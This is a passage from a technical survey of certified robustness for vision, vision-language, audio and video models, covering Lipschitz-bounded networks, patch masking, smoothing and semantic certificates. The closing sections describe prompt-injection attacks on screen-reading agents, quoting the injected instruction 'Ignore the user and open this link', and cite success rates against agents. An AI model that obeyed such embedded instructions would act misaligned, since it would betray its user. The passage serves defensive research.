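
Suppose a network gives each class a score and has a Lipschitz constant of L in ℓ2. Changing the image by r then moves the list of scores by at most Lr. An attacker does best by splitting this movement equally between lowering the leading score and raising the runner-up. By Pythagoras, each score can move by Lr/√2, so the lead shrinks by at most √2·Lr. The certified radius is therefore

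$$R=\frac{F_A-F_B}{\sqrt2\,L},$$

where F_A and F_B are the top two scores. If a filter with L = 1 scores a picture 1.9 for "harmless" and 1.2 for "harmful", the lead is 0.7 and the radius is 0.49. At that distance, the worst possible attack would bring both scores to about 1.55. With L = 10, the same lead would give a radius of only 0.05.

The denominator √2·L is an upper limit on the constant for the difference between the two scores, and a certifier who knows the last layer can often find a lower one. CLIP, for example, compares the image vector u with text vectors t_A and t_B of length 1. If the image encoder has constant K, the radius is

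$$R=\frac{u\cdot(t_A-t_B)}{K\,\|t_A-t_B\|}.$$

CLIP also scales u to length 1, but this doesn't change which caption scores highest, so the certifier can ignore it. For two captions with a similarity of 0.8, ‖t_A − t_B‖ is 0.63, compared with 1.41 for perpendicular vectors, so the same lead gives more than twice the radius. However, similar captions usually have tiny leads. If u has length 1 and K = 1, a lead of 0.02 between these two captions gives a radius of 0.03, while a lead of 0.9 between captions with perpendicular vectors gives 0.64.

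*How Much Data Is Enough?* (2025) points out that CLIP's scores have a known Lipschitz constant with respect to the text vectors, without any special design. For changes to the pixels, the bound depends on K.

### Why ordinary networks have useless bounds

The simplest bound on a network's constant is the product of its layers' constants. For a linear layer, the constant is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. ReLU has a constant of 1.

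The product of the layers' constants can be far larger than the network's true constant, because the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most. Suppose a layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, so their true constant is 1, but the product of their constants is 4. With twelve such pairs, the true constant is still 1 and the product is about 17 million. Computing the exact constant of a network is NP-hard.

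Even with an exact Lipschitz constant, an ordinary network's certified radius would be small. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a review by Brau, Piras and colleagues (October 2026), compares two classifiers on the same CIFAR-10 picture. ResNet-56, an ordinary network, had a lead of 10.2, but that lead fell to zero at a distance of about 0.07, so no valid certificate could exceed that distance. A network built with a constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24, which requires a lead of only 0.34.

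### Orthogonal layers

Dividing every weight matrix by its largest singular value brings the product of these values down to 1, but it also shrinks each matrix's other singular values by the same factor. If a useful feature lies in a direction that each layer then shrinks to 80% of its size, less than 0.5% of it remains after 24 layers, and the certificates would be correct but nearly worthless.

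An orthogonal matrix, one with WᵀW = I, preserves the length of every vector because all its singular values are 1. Using these matrices keeps the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants at 1 without shrinking any feature. Designers of these networks often replace ReLU too, since it sets negative numbers to zero. Taking absolute values or sorting numbers in pairs, for example, also has a constant of 1 but loses less information.

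Ordinary training steps would soon make the weight matrices non-orthogonal. Adding a penalty to the training objective keeps them approximately orthogonal. Training an unrestricted matrix θ and using exp(θ − θᵀ) as the weights keeps them exactly orthogonal, but takes extra computation at every training step. A third option is to change the optimiser so that it moves only from one orthogonal matrix to another.

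Training also has to produce a large gap between the right class's score and the others. A common method adds √2·ε to the scores of the wrong classes during training, which trains the network to produce the gap needed to certify a radius of ε.

### LipNeXt

The largest networks of this kind are the LipNeXt models from January 2026, with 1 and 2 billion parameters. Their optimiser multiplies each weight matrix by a small rotation, which keeps it orthogonal. Computing the rotation exactly would require an infinite series, so LipNeXt usually keeps only the first few terms. In a two-dimensional example, the shortest version of the series stretches vectors by up to 2 parts in 10 million per update, or 0.2% after 10,000 updates. To correct this error, the training program replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of every pass through the data.

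An image network also has to combine information from different positions. LipNeXt does this by shifting a sixteenth of the numbers stored at each position up to the neighbouring one, and equal shares down, left and right. Numbers that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite edge, so the shift only rearranges them and preserves length. *LipNeXt* proves that, with wrapped edges, a convolution applied to each channel separately preserves length only if it is a shift, possibly with a change of sign. Removing the shifts lowered accuracy on unmodified CIFAR-10 pictures from 85.0% to 62.2%.

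The table shows results on ImageNet. The developers trained a separate model for each radius, so each certified accuracy has its own clean accuracy (accuracy on unmodified pictures).

| Model | Parameters | Clean, radius-1 model | Certified at 1 | Clean, radius-0.14 model | Certified at 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 18.8% | 14.2% | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| BRONet, extra pictures | 86 million | – | – | 52.3% | 40.7% |
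| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 40.2% | 21.1% | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 41.0% | 22.4% | 57.0% | 41.2% |

The smaller radius is exactly 36/255, enough to change one pixel value by 36 steps or 1,296 values by one step each. At that radius, LipNeXt is only half a point ahead of BRONet, an earlier network that trained on additional computer-generated pictures and has less than a twentieth of the parameters. LipNeXt's improvement over earlier Lipschitz networks is much clearer at radius 1.

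The LipNeXt paper gives no accuracies for randomized smoothing, but the smoothing results described earlier are higher at radius 1, at 37% for Cohen and colleagues and 54.3% for Carlini and colleagues. One of Cohen's classifiers had a clean accuracy of 44%, close to LipNeXt's 41%, and a certified accuracy of 33% at radius 1, about ten points more than LipNeXt. However, LipNeXt's certificates are deterministic and take one run each.

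Making the network larger raises certified accuracy slowly. Doubling it from 1 to 2 billion parameters added 1.3 percentage points at radius 1, and reaching 54.3% at that rate would take about 25 more doublings. On a subset of 400 classes, quadrupling the width raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%, while going from 32 to 128 layers at a fixed width added only 0.6 points.

A deterministic guarantee also holds only if the computer's arithmetic is accurate enough. Brau and colleagues warn that the power method, a common way to find a matrix's largest singular value, approaches it from below, so stopping early makes the certified radius too large. LipNeXt doesn't use this method, but it trains in a low-precision number format. If each of the 64 matrices in its 32 blocks stretched vectors by 0.2%, the product would be 1.14 and the reported radii would be 14% too large. An operator could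 fix this by computing an upper bound on each trained matrix's largest singular value and dividing every radius by the product of these bounds.

### Why attention has no finite constant

LipNeXt contains no attention, and this is the main obstacle to using the same approach in a vision-language model. The difficulty with attention comes from multiplying queries by keys, as it does with interval bounds. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023) attributes the difficulty to the softmax, but the softmax has a Lipschitz constant of only one half.

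Suppose each token in an attention layer is a single number that serves as its own query, key and value. With tokens 0, 10 and −10, the first token's scores are all zero, so its output is the plain average of the three values, which is 0. Changing that token to 0.01 moves its output to 0.67, which is 67 times the change in the token. If the other tokens are 100 and −100, the same change moves the output by 57.5, or 5,750 times the change in the token. This factor grows without limit as the other two tokens move further from zero, so the layer has no finite Lipschitz constant that holds for all inputs.

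Real activations are limited in size, so bounds exist for restricted sets of inputs. Luo and colleagues list several, including one from Castin and colleagues for n tokens with vectors of length at most δ:

$$\sqrt3\,\|W_V\|\sqrt{\|A\|^2\delta^4(4n+1)+n}.$$

W_V is the value matrix, A combines the query and key matrices, and ‖·‖ is the largest singular value. The bound grows roughly with the square root of the number of tokens and the square of the token vectors' length. It is about 10,600 for one attention head with 576 tokens of length 32, 64 entries per key, and query, key and value matrices that do not stretch any vector. Multiplying this bound across 24 layers gives about 10^97. A later bound by Yudin and colleagues uses the actual attention weights, but it also grows with the square of the activations.

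Layer normalisation adds to the problem because it divides by a standard deviation that can be close to zero. Software usually adds a small constant to the variance to prevent division by zero, but with a constant of 10⁻⁶, the layer can still magnify a change 1,000 times.

### Replacing or removing attention

In 2021 Kim and colleagues replaced the product of query and key with the negative squared distance between them. Their bound no longer depends on the size of the activations, but it still grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of tokens. In the 576-token example, it is about 51 per layer, down from 10,600, but this still multiplies to 10^41 over 24 layers. LipsFormer instead compares queries and keys by the angle between them and replaces layer normalisation with subtracting the mean. Its bound grows with the square of the number of tokens.

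In *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026) treat each attention layer as one gradient descent step on a convex function. If the step is short enough, it never moves two points further apart, so the layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1 with respect to the token being updated. They also prove that such networks can approximate any function with matching limits on its Lipschitz constants, however many tokens there are. But the constant of 1 holds only while the other tokens stay fixed, and a change to an image can alter every patch. For changes to the other tokens, they prove only that some finite constant exists, so the theory doesn't yet give a usable certified radius for images.

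Experiments suggest that attention lowers certified accuracy much more than clean accuracy. *CertViT* (2023) trains vision transformers with Kim's distance-based attention and reduces their Lipschitz constants. *LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) uses a transformer-based design but replaces attention with shifts. The table compares both with a 64-million-parameter LipNeXt at radius 36/255.

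| Network | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, certified | TinyImageNet, clean | TinyImageNet, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CertViT | 75.1% | 33.1% | 36.3% | 2.3% |
| LipShiFT | 71.8% | 63.2% | 36.2% | 28.1% |
| LipNeXt | 81.5% | 71.2% | 42.5% | 32.0% |

On TinyImageNet, CertViT and LipShiFT classify almost the same share of unmodified pictures correctly, but LipShiFT certifies 12 times as many. LipShiFT's certified figures may be somewhat too high, because Menon and colleagues multiply the network's constant by one minus the dropout rate, the share of numbers that training randomly sets to zero. As usually implemented, dropout has no effect after training, so this step would make the constant too small. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and consider Lipschitz-bounded transformers better suited to stabilising training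 than to certification.

### Language models with enforced constants

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained language models while limiting the norm of every weight matrix after each step. They removed layer normalisation and divided the attention scores by the dimension of the keys instead of its square root. This scaling gives attention a Lipschitz constant of 1 as long as the activations stay small.

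Newhouse and colleagues also replaced the sum of each layer's input and output with a weighted average. In a standard transformer, that sum can double a change in the input even when the layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so 12 layers can magnify the change 4,096 times. With the weighted average, each of 12 layers would keep 11/12 of its input and add 1/12 of its output, so the total constant stays at 1.

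The table shows their results for models with 145 million parameters. Accuracy is the share of next tokens in internet text that the model predicts correctly.

| Model | Proven constant | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Tight limits | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Looser limits | 10^110 | 36.5% | 292 |
| Loosest limits | 10^264 | 39.5% | 160 |

The constrained model that matched the standard model's accuracy had a proven Lipschitz bound of 10^264 and needed four times as much training text. Its real constant is probably far smaller, since the activations stayed low, but a certificate can use only the proven bound. Another model predicted Shakespeare's text with 60% accuracy and a constant below 2, but it was much smaller, with three layers and 2 million parameters, and predicting the next letter is an easier task.

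Even the constant of 10 gives a weaker guarantee than it appears to, because Newhouse and colleagues measure changes by their root mean square, which averages over all the entries of a vector. The output has one score for each of about 50,000 tokens, so a small average change could come from a large change to only two scores. In the worst case, changing every input vector by r in this measure could shrink the top token's lead by about 3,200r. A lead of 3 would then guarantee the next token only against changes of up to about 0.1% of an input vector's size. Using the actual output weights of the two leading tokens, as in the caption example, could improve this guarantee considerably.

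### What a vision-language model would need

A certificate for the answer needs a bound on the image encoder, the projection and the language model. The projection is the easiest to bound because it treats each image vector separately, so its Lipschitz constant doesn't grow with the number of vectors. A single matrix that maps 1,024 numbers to 5,120 can preserve length exactly. A two-layer projection with GELU between its matrices needs only a division by 1.13, GELU's constant.

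The encoder would probably have to do without attention. A Lipschitz constant of 1 would still let it give different pictures well-separated vectors. If the pixel values of two 224 × 224 photographs differ by 0.3 on average (root mean square), the photographs are 116 apart in ℓ2, and their vectors can be just as far apart. But LipNeXt was trained on labelled classes, and the LipNeXt paper leaves training on large collections of images and captions to future work. Nobody knows yet how much of CLIP's broad knowledge such an encoder could learn.

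Judging by the 145-million-parameter results, the language model would currently lose nearly half its accuracy if its Lipschitz constant were bounded as well. The certified radius for a whole answer would also be only the smallest of its tokens' radii.

The more practical option is to make the certified decision before the language model runs. For example, a classifier on the encoder's vector could label a robot's path as clear or blocked. If the language model then receives the picture as well, the certificate covers only that label. If it receives the label as text and no picture, its input is the same for every image within the certified radius, so the certificate extends to the full answer (with any random choices held fixed). The drawback is that the language model then has no other information about the picture.

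Operators who want to keep an existing encoder can use randomized smoothing, which adds noise to the input. Brau and colleagues explain that this also enforces a Lipschitz constant. If p is the smoothed probability of a class, then Φ⁻¹(p) has a constant of at most 1/σ whatever the base model contains, so σ = 0.5 gives a constant of at most 2. This is why Xia and colleagues could certify CLIP's features despite its attention layers.

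Lipschitz certificates also exist for text. Luo and colleagues describe LipsLev, a convolutional text classifier whose scores change by at most 1 for each character an attacker inserts, deletes or replaces. In principle, a filter could add an image score to a text score and certify its decision against simultaneous changes to both inputs. If k edits lower the lead by at most k and an image change of size r lowers it by at most √2·r, a lead of 3 covers one edit together with any image change smaller than 1.41. However, adding the scores would miss many hateful memes. If swapping the picture makes a kind caption cruel and a cruel caption kind, no sum of separate scores can correctly label all four combinations of picture and caption.

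## Patches, rotations, sound and written instructions in images

Most of the certificates described so far cover changes that are small in ℓ2 or ℓ∞. Many changes an attacker can make to a real scene are large in both. A sticker covering 2% of a 224 × 224 picture can move 3,072 pixel values across their whole range, an ℓ2 change of up to 55. Smoothing typically certifies radii of only 1 to 4. Some of these larger changes have certificates, but each needs its own description of what the attacker may do.

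### Hiding the patch

In a patch attack, the attacker can put anything inside one small region anywhere in the image. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) certifies image classifiers with a set of masks chosen so that at least one hides the patch wherever it is. Lu and colleagues later used the same kind of mask set for robots.

Suppose a picture is a row of six white pixels, and the attacker may repaint any two adjacent pixels. The classifier outputs "dark" if any visible pixel is black and "bright" otherwise, so one patch can fool it. Five grey masks, applied one at a time over pixels 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5 and 5–6, cover every possible patch. If the attacker blackens pixels 3 and 4, the classifier outputs "bright" under the mask on 3–4 and "dark" under the other four, so a majority vote would give the wrong answer.

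When the answer under one mask differs from the majority, PatchCleanser instead adds each mask in the set as a second mask and checks whether the answer stays the same. With pixels 3–4 hidden, the answer is "bright" under every second mask, so the system returns "bright". If no minority answer passes this test, the system returns the majority answer.

A clean picture is certified if the model labels it correctly under every pair of masks. For any given patch, at least one mask hides it, and the model then gives the correct label whichever second mask is added. If the first mask leaves part of the patch visible, the model may give a wrong label, but adding a second mask that hides the patch restores the correct one. The system rejects the wrong label because the two answers disagree.

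Checking only single masks gives a weaker guarantee. An attacker can't make the predictions under all the masks match on a wrong label, but can make them differ, which raises an alarm without revealing the right label. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) calls this certified detection, as opposed to certified recovery, and notes that such systems often have to use a fallback.

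Using fewer masks saves time, but each mask must be larger. Three masks of three pixels, over 1–3, 3–5 and 4–6, also cover every patch in the example, but the first and last together hide the entire row. Xiang and colleagues used 36 masks for ImageNet. For a 32 × 32 pixel patch, each mask is 64 × 64 pixels and hides 8% of the image. The table shows their results with a vision transformer.

| Square patch, share of picture | Certified accuracy |
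|---|---|
| 1% | 66.4% |
| 2% | 62.1% |
| 3% | 59.0% |
| 8% | 46.1% |
| 25% | 20.5% |

In 2021 this was a large advance, since the best earlier method reached only 26.0% certified accuracy against a patch covering 2% of the image. Accuracy on clean images was 83.9%, less than one percentage point below the undefended model's. The guarantee depends on the assumed patch shape. In a test on 500 images, certified accuracy fell from 68.2% for a square patch covering 1% of the image to 49.8% when the attacker could use any rectangle of that area.

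More recent figures for certified detection are somewhat higher. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports 70.1% and 73.6% on ImageNet for a 2% patch, depending on the classifier, but these systems may respond to an attack by only raising an alarm.

### Patches on vision-language models

Physical patches work on vision-language models. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) tested small models on locating objects and counted only pictures in which a plain grey patch did no harm. Failure rates ranged from 9.2% for MiniCPM-V 4.6 to 57.7% for InternVL3-2B, compared with 18.2% to 78.3% for ordinary object detectors. The two most vulnerable vision-language models begin their output with a token that determines whether they report a box, so an attacker only has to suppress that token.

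Apart from the robot certificates of Lu and colleagues, no masking certificate for a vision-language model seems to exist. PatchCleanser's certificates apply only to clean pictures with known labels. *MRCert* (2026) certifies pictures that may already contain a patch, but its tests use image classifiers. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models Against Patched Visual Prompt Injectors* (2024) takes a majority vote over randomly altered pictures, which greatly reduced the success of patch attacks on popular models. This defence relies on the observation that random changes to a patch usually break the attack, but a future patch might tolerate them.

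The masking proof could also be applied to a vision-language model with a fixed list of answers. With 36 masks, the model would have to answer for 666 masked versions of each picture, 36 with a single mask and 630 with a pair. This would take about 25 seconds per picture at the speed Seferis and colleagues measured for LLaVA 1.6.

Answers about what a picture contains could be certified separately for each object. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) treats each kind of object as a separate yes-or-no decision and certifies each decision with PatchCleanser. Its average precision, a score that penalises both missed objects and false reports, was 85.3% on clean COCO photographs and was guaranteed to be at least 44.9% under any single patch attack.

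Scattered pixel changes are much harder to certify against than a patch. Botocan, Meier and Dolamic (2024), in *Sparse vs Contiguous Adversarial Pixel Perturbations in Multimodal Models*, attacked four models that match images with text, using only the models' outputs. Changing one 4 × 4 block of pixels, or 0.019% of the picture, made ALIGN misclassify 99% of the images. The other three models were more vulnerable to scattered changes.

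On a 224 × 224 picture, 36 masks that each hide 3% of the pixels are enough to cover every possible position of the block. Sixteen scattered pixels can be arranged in far too many ways for a fixed set of masks. Voting on random samples of pixels can handle them, but each sample can include at most about 4% of the picture, because a larger one would contain an altered pixel more than half of the time.

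### One region of a screen

Software agents that operate a computer usually work from screenshots, and an attacker may control part of the screen, such as an advertisement or a post. *MIP against Agent* (2025) showed that altered image patches there can make agents perform harmful actions across different user requests and screen layouts.

Masking works less well here because screens contain much less redundancy than photographs. An advertisement of 300 × 250 pixels takes up 3.6% of a 1,920 × 1,080 screen, but covering all its possible positions with 36 masks requires masks of 570 × 388 pixels. People and classifiers can usually recognise a dog in a photograph with two such pieces missing, but an agent that has to press "Send" can't find the button when a mask hides it. The masked answers then differ, so the certifier can't certify the click.

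If the operator knows which region of a screenshot is untrusted, a single mask is enough. Software can blank out an advertisement, for example, before the agent receives the screenshot, so nothing in that region can affect the agent. This doesn't work when the agent has to read the region, such as when the user asks for a summary of a post.

Adding noise can stop some of these attacks even when it provides no certificate. In *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments* (2025), noise of up to 8/255 reduced attack success on one website to 11.8% for an agent based on LLaVA-1.5 and 1.1% for another agent. The noise also visibly degraded the screenshots, and an attacker could anticipate the noise and design a patch that works despite it.

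### Brightness, rotation and scaling

A brightness change adds the same number to every pixel value, so the attacker chooses only one number. The defender can randomise that same number. The smoothed model brightens or darkens each copy by a random amount, drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation σ_b, and takes a vote. The ordinary proof then applies in one dimension, and the decision is safe for any brightness shift smaller than

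$$\sigma_b\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

With σ_b = 0.3 and p_A = 0.9, the guarantee covers brightness shifts of up to 0.38, or 98 steps in every pixel value (ignoring values that hit pure black or white). On a 224 × 224 image, a shift that large is an ℓ2 change of 149. Pixel noise with σ = 0.5 gives an ℓ2 radius of only 0.64 for the same p_A.

Randomly changing the brightness leaves shapes intact, so the base model can still recognise the object and one class still wins the vote by a wide margin. The certificate covers a long distance, but only along a single line in a space of 150,528 dimensions. If the attacker also changes one pixel separately, the guarantee no longer applies.

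Rotation also has one parameter, but rotating a digital picture blends neighbouring pixels. Rotating by 10° and then by 5° therefore gives a slightly different picture from rotating by 15° at once, so the simple proof fails. *TSS* (2020) instead checks a fine grid of angles. At each angle, it uses ordinary pixel noise to certify an ℓ2 ball large enough to contain the pictures for all angles up to the next grid point.

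Covering a 60° range of rotation in steps of 0.1° takes about 600 images. Adding a second parameter with 600 steps, such as scaling, raises this to 360,000. The method works because there are few parameters. A grid with only three settings for every pixel value would have 3^150,528 points.

The table shows results from *TSS* on ImageNet, with accuracy under a search for the worst setting in the last column.

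| Change | Certified accuracy | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness ±40% | 70.0% | 70.4% |
| Rotation ±30° | 30.4% | 37.8% |
| Rotation ±30° and brightness ±20% | 26.8% | 36.8% |
| Scaling ±30% and brightness ±30% | 23.4% | 36.0% |

The brightness certificate is almost exact, since accuracy under attack and certified accuracy differ by less than half a percentage point. Rotation lowers accuracy much more, even without certification, so better certification alone could add only about seven points. The method works with any base model. It could cover a vision-language model if a judge model sorted the answers, but nobody seems to have tested this.

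### Changes of meaning

Weather, style and shape have no formula like the one for brightness. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* uses CLIP's text vectors to describe such changes. Two prompts, such as "a photo of gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza", define a plane in the space of vectors. The method rotates the part of the image vector that lies in this plane towards the second prompt and leaves the rest alone. At an angle φ, the lead of one class over another is

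$$A\cos\varphi+B\sin\varphi+C,$$

where A, B and C are known numbers. Solving for the angles at which this lead is zero gives every point where the prediction can change. In one example, a picture of gyoza keeps its label for the first 77% of the way towards "triangular" and then becomes a samosa.

The calculation is exact, but it certifies a path of vectors that may not correspond to any photograph. To test how well the paths match real changes, the researchers compared the share of each path on which the prediction stayed the same with the share for a sequence of pictures. The two shares differed by an average of 6.9 percentage points for the colour of pets in generated pictures, but by 26.8 points for the viewpoint of aircraft in real ones. They also acknowledge that there is no objective scale for what counts as "big", so the end of the path is a matter of choice.

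### Sound

Speech software commonly records 16,000 samples per second, so a 30-second recording has 480,000 numbers, more than a LLaVA-1.5 image. Gaussian noise works on these numbers as it does on pixels. Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, certified a small classifier that recognises spoken keywords in one-second clips. At σ = 0.02, it labelled 92.1% of the clips correctly with a positive radius, and the median radius was 0.064.

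To judge this radius, audio researchers compare the ℓ2 length of the recording x with that of the change δ, in decibels:

$$20\log_{10}\frac{\|x\|_2}{\|\delta\|_2}.$$

A higher number of decibels means a quieter change, and every 20 decibels reduces its amplitude by a factor of ten. The median radius corresponds to 66 decibels, or a change whose ℓ2 norm is 1/2,000 of the recording's. For five-second clips of environmental sounds, the same radius corresponds to 73 decibels, because longer recordings have a larger ℓ2 norm. Ordinary conversation is about 60 decibels above the threshold of hearing, so a change 66 decibels quieter than that is inaudible.

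The median radius is also the largest that 10,000 unanimous votes can give at this σ, so stronger noise would certify larger changes. But real attacks use changes much larger than those certified here. Olivier and Raj (2021) found in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* that a standard attack could make an undefended speech recogniser output a chosen sentence with a change at 27 decibels. Certifying a one-second clip against changes of that size would require noise nearly twice as loud as the speech, even if all 10,000 copies agreed.

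Park and colleagues also warn that two systems can report the same radius for different guarantees. Most audio models convert the waveform into a table of energy by time and frequency. Adding noise to this table gives a certificate for changes to the table, which doesn't translate into a radius for the sound itself. Adding noise to the table certified 68.4% of the environmental sound clips, and adding it to the waveform certified 65.5%, but the two figures aren't comparable.

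### Transcripts and playback through air

A transcript is a sequence of words, so voting on whole transcripts fails, as it does for free-text answers. Olivier and Raj report that 100 noisy copies of a recording typically produced 100 different transcripts, so they chose the most common word at each position instead. With 16 copies per recording, the attacker had to make the change loud enough to hear, lowering the signal-to-noise ratio from 27 decibels to 14 at σ = 0.01 and to 8 at σ = 0.02. These results come from tests against particular attacks and are not certificates.

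They also proved a theorem that treats transcription as a vote between two classes. They fix a reference sentence and count a noisy transcript as a "yes" if its word error rate relative to that sentence is below some limit. If the probability p of a "yes" is above one half, then for any change to the audio smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p), more than half of the noisy transcripts stay below the limit. A transcript with a low error rate can still contain a serious mistake, since leaving out "not" counts as only one word error.

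Olivier and Raj computed no certified radii because each one would take thousands of runs. The theorem covers the individual noisy transcripts but not the combined one that the user receives. However, word edits define a distance between transcripts, so Kumar and Goldstein's center smoothing could in principle certify a single output.

When an attack is played through a loudspeaker, the room's acoustics make each recorded sample a weighted sum of the current sound and echoes of earlier sound. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) simulates this with measured room responses that take about half a second (about 8,000 samples) to fade. Sounds add together in air, so an ordinary certificate still applies to an attacker's loudspeaker as long as the budget limits the attack as the microphone records it.

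The room also changes the honest speaker's voice, and a norm measures this change badly. Moving the microphone back by 2 cm delays the sound by one sample. No listener would notice, but almost every number in the recording changes. Smoothing over volume or delay would be possible, as with brightness, but a full room response has thousands of parameters.

The attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) searches among versions of a recording that a voice-conversion system could produce, instead of making small changes to the waveform. A listener hears the same words in each version. According to the paper, existing speech defences, including smoothing, largely assume changes to the waveform.

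There seems to be no certificate for audio language models, which take sound and answer in text. Park and colleagues mention earlier certified work on audio only for speech recognition and speaker recognition.

### Video

Only 4 of the 65 works in Jain and colleagues' table specifically attack video, and certificates for video are even rarer. A video of T frames has T times as many pixel values as a single frame, so changing every value by a fixed amount produces an ℓ2 change √T times as large. Changing every value by one brightness step has an ℓ2 size of 1.5 for a single 224 × 224 frame, 6.1 for 16 frames and 26 for the 300 frames of a ten-second clip.

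If the scene hardly moves, a model can average over the frames and tolerate √T times as much noise, which cancels the growth. If the answer depends on something visible in only one frame, the extra frames don't help, and the attacker can use the entire ℓ2 budget on that frame.

How freely an attacker can move a patch matters most. If the patch stays in the same place in every frame, the 36 masks used for a single picture also work for the whole video. If it can move between frames, a 16-frame video requires 36^16, or about 10^25, combinations of masks. Lu and colleagues avoid this by certifying each camera picture and robot movement separately, which suits robots but not questions about the whole video.

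### Instructions that anyone can read

An attacker can also write "Ignore the user and open this link" in a picture. *VPI-Bench* (2025) placed malicious visual instructions on web pages in 306 test cases. Attacks succeeded up to 51% of the time on agents that control a whole computer and up to 100% on those that control only a browser. Existing defences helped little. Audio language models have the same problem with spoken commands. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection* (2025), models that followed instructions better tended to be less robust.

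A norm can't describe an attack that uses written instructions in an image. The model reads the words correctly, and there may never have been a clean version of the page to measure a distance from. If the agent obeys the instruction, a large certified radius around the screenshot proves only that it would also obey the instruction in slightly altered screenshots. Masking protects against text that fits inside a patch, but only when the right action doesn't depend on what the patch hides.

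The survey by Jain and colleagues defines adversarial changes by limits on their ℓp norms, yet its list of attacks includes commands hidden in images and audio.

Filters for suspicious images don't solve the problem either. *MIRAGE* (2026) generated realistic injected content for ten mobile applications, and all five agents it tested were vulnerable. A screen's realism did not predict whether the attack succeeded. A ban on following any instruction in an image would be too strict, since users want agents to follow road signs and the directions on a form. It would also miss attacks that contain no instructions. *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (2026) misled models from eight families by adding harmless-looking icons to screenshots.

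Whether an agent should follow a sentence depends on who wrote it and what the user wants, and the pixels may reveal neither. A useful specification would therefore limit the agent's actions instead of the changes to the picture. If q is the user's request and x the screenshot, it could require

$$\text{actions}(q,x)\subseteq\text{Allowed}(q)\quad\text{for every image }x.$$

For example, if a user asks for a summary of their inbox, the model might be allowed to open messages but not send them. This rule can be defined without a clean image or a norm.

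Some systems already enforce rules of this kind. CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, specifies which tools an agent may call and where information from untrusted sources may go. *CaMeLoT* (2026) combines these policies with temporal logic, a formal language for the order of events, so that software can check them before the agent runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the approach to screenshots. One model writes the complete plan, including its branches, before any screenshot arrives, so text in a picture can't add a step to the plan. A separate model then answers the questions in the plan about what is on the screen.

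It can still influence which branch the agent takes or where it clicks. A certificate for the second model's answers could help protect against small patches and pixel changes, so the two kinds of guarantee complement each other.

The argument that specifications are missing is strongest for tasks in which the image must determine the action. If a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in a photograph, the amount and the account number come from the image. A forged invoice with the attacker's account number passes any rule that allows one payment to the account shown. A stricter rule could allow payments only to suppliers on an approved list, but somebody would have to maintain the list, and the agent would have to ask before paying a new supplier.
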